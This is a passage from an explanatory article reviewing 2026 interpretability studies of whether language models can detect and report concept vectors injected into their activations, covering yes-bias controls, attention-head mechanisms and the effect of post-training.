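When the first message only briefly explained the experiment, the injection had almost no effect, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the message also included a document on how such introspection could work, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent, so "no" was still the more likely answer on average. These figures are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

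The document uses Janus's argument, and the researchers cite Janus as the source. It restates the post's account of the two information highways and the C(m + n, n) paths, and tells the model that claims that it can't introspect are incorrect. It also includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

This doesn't confirm Janus's argument, because a text can change a model's answers without being true. The researchers compared the introspection document with several others of similar length. They measured accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The introspection document gave about 70 percent, while the others gave at most 57 percent. But accuracy rose to 84 percent when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had changed the model's weights. When they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly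 salient", meaningless Latin filler also gave 84 percent.

The document had very different effects in other models:

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did much better without the explanatory document. With it, Llama gave "yes" a probability of 97 percent even when there was no injection. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model improved with any of the documents, including one about gardening. The explanation therefore probably did not teach these models how to read their caches. More likely, it changed how readily they said "yes" and, in the Qwen models, how much that answer depended on the injection.

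The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the 32-billion-parameter model than in its output. The difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48 and peaked in layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent after an injection. The signal then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

The cache also contained some information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. With the introspection document, the answers decoded at layer 62 contained 1.05 bits of information about the right concept, roughly enough to narrow nine options to four or five. The results varied widely by concept. Decoding gave "programming" almost 100 percent probability when it was the injected concept, but also an average of 43 percent across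 all nine injections. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

### Could the injection just make "yes" more likely?

An injection might simply make a model less sure of its usual "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this with unrelated questions. Answers to clear factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. The largest shift on the introspection question was 39.1 points, and random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on it. Under several prompts, though, answers to the questions the model often gets wrong shifted more than answers to the introspection question.

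In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used stricter controls on the much larger Qwen3-235B. They injected vectors and asked the model whether it detected a thought in another model. At many layers, it said "yes" as often as when asked about itself. At layer 30 it said "yes" more often about itself, but at one injection strength it also claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. Some of the apparent detection is therefore probably a bias toward saying "yes", although the researchers still found an effect beyond this bias at some layers.

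A task without a yes-or-no question avoids most of this problem. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten labeled tokens. In some trials, they added a concept vector to the residual stream at one of these tokens and asked which token they had changed. The model had to answer with the token's label or "none", and the researchers scored only the first token of its answer.

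| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. A general bias towards "yes" can't help the model name the right position, and an injection at an earlier token can affect the answer only through attention. The averages somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in an earlier round. Llama also named a position in 37 percent of the trials without an injection.

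Zou and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that produced the answers. In each model, one or two "router" heads helped select the position. When they redirected these heads to a different candidate, the model most often named that candidate instead. A group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any change. These heads responded more strongly to concepts that models located well, because injecting those concepts changed the keys and values in ways that better fitted the heads' weights.

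The router heads attended mainly to the token just after the changed one, so some information about the change must have moved one position to the right before these heads read it. Janus's count of routes includes relays like this one.

### An alarm without a message?

A model could detect an injection without knowing what the vector means, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that this usually happens. They tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54 percent of coherent answers and Llama in 32 percent, but neither named the right concept in more than 14 percent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected.

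Lederman and Mahowald also removed the vector before Qwen began its answer. Qwen still reported injections about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in the middle or upper layers. They conclude that the model first detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. If the vector is still present, it gradually pushes the guess towards the right word.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the model could pick the concept from a list, which seems to contradict this. They removed the vector before asking and shuffled the numbers, so a bias toward saying the injected word couldn't produce the right answer. But Lederman and Mahowald object that information can persist in the cache without the model recognizing it as something that happened to it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their results, the most information about the concept appeared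 under a prompt where detection was no better than chance.

Whether a model reports an injection still depends partly on which vector is injected. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a Qwen model that takes images and text reported 61 percent of concept injections but only 9 percent of injections in random directions. It named the concept in 3.3 percent of trials. The model evidently responded to something about the vector's direction that it couldn't describe.

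In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models specifically detect injections. They added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. The models' reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

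Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents facts about its own states, not just that those states affect its answer. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector became too long would detect many injections, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense. Zou and colleagues set a lower standard. They count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it.

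The lower standard is enough for Janus's argument. An alarm that responds to changed keys and values gives the model access to a past state, even if the alarm indicates only that something was unusual. It doesn't show that the model can describe that state or identify where it came from.

### How post-training affects the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what determines whether Gemma 3 27B reports an injection. It found two kinds of features in the model's MLPs. "Gate" features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, make the model answer "no" by default. "Evidence carriers" in the layers just above the injection respond to unusual activity and suppress the gates. Hundreds of thousands of these carriers each contribute a little. When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1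 percent.

In this experiment, disabling attention after the injection made little difference, whereas Zou and colleagues found that a few attention heads were crucial. This is probably because Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's method, so the vector was already present at the positions where the model answered. In the ten-token task, attention had to bring the information from elsewhere. The gates and carriers therefore explain how a model turns a signal into a report, but not how it reads that signal from an earlier position.

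The ability to tell the two kinds of trials apart came from post-training. Without it, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, false reports were still common after training on example answers. They nearly disappeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs, and the model then reported an injection 14 percentage points more often in trials that had one than in trials that didn't. When they shuffled which answer in each pair was labeled as better, the difference was close to zero.

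Post-training seems, among other things, to teach the model to answer "no" reliably when nothing has been injected, without which a "yes" would mean very little. But it can also suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's residual stream that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. In a separate test, adding a single trained vector to the model's activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false reports. The model could evidently detect many more injections than it normally reported. Similar suppression may explain why the signal in the cache experiment faded in the last layers, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested this.

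### From injected states to ordinary ones

As Lindsey points out, models don't encounter concept injection during ordinary training, so these tests may overstate or understate what models can do with their own states. A model may detect an injected vector because it is unusual, even if it can't detect ordinary states. But a model might also have more practice at reading states that arise naturally.

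A model may need training to report a state, even when information about that state is present where the model forms its answer. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pain state that changed a model's behavior and could still be decoded at that point. Without training, the model almost never reported the state more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

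The cache-only and ten-token experiments show that some models' answers depend on earlier internal states that the text doesn't reveal, and that the key-value stream carries information about those states. So far, models have mostly reported that something was unusual, sometimes where it was, and less reliably what it contained. None of these tests shows that a model can describe how it reached an ordinary conclusion.

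A more natural test could use the rhyming poem, for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the word "rabbit" by the line break. Researchers could stop the model there and ask whether the planned word names an animal, then repeat the question after replacing the model's internal representation of "rabbit" with that of "green" at the line break. The model couldn't answer correctly just by producing the planned word. If its answer changed from "yes" to "no" while the text stayed the same, it would have reported something about its plan rather than only carrying it out.
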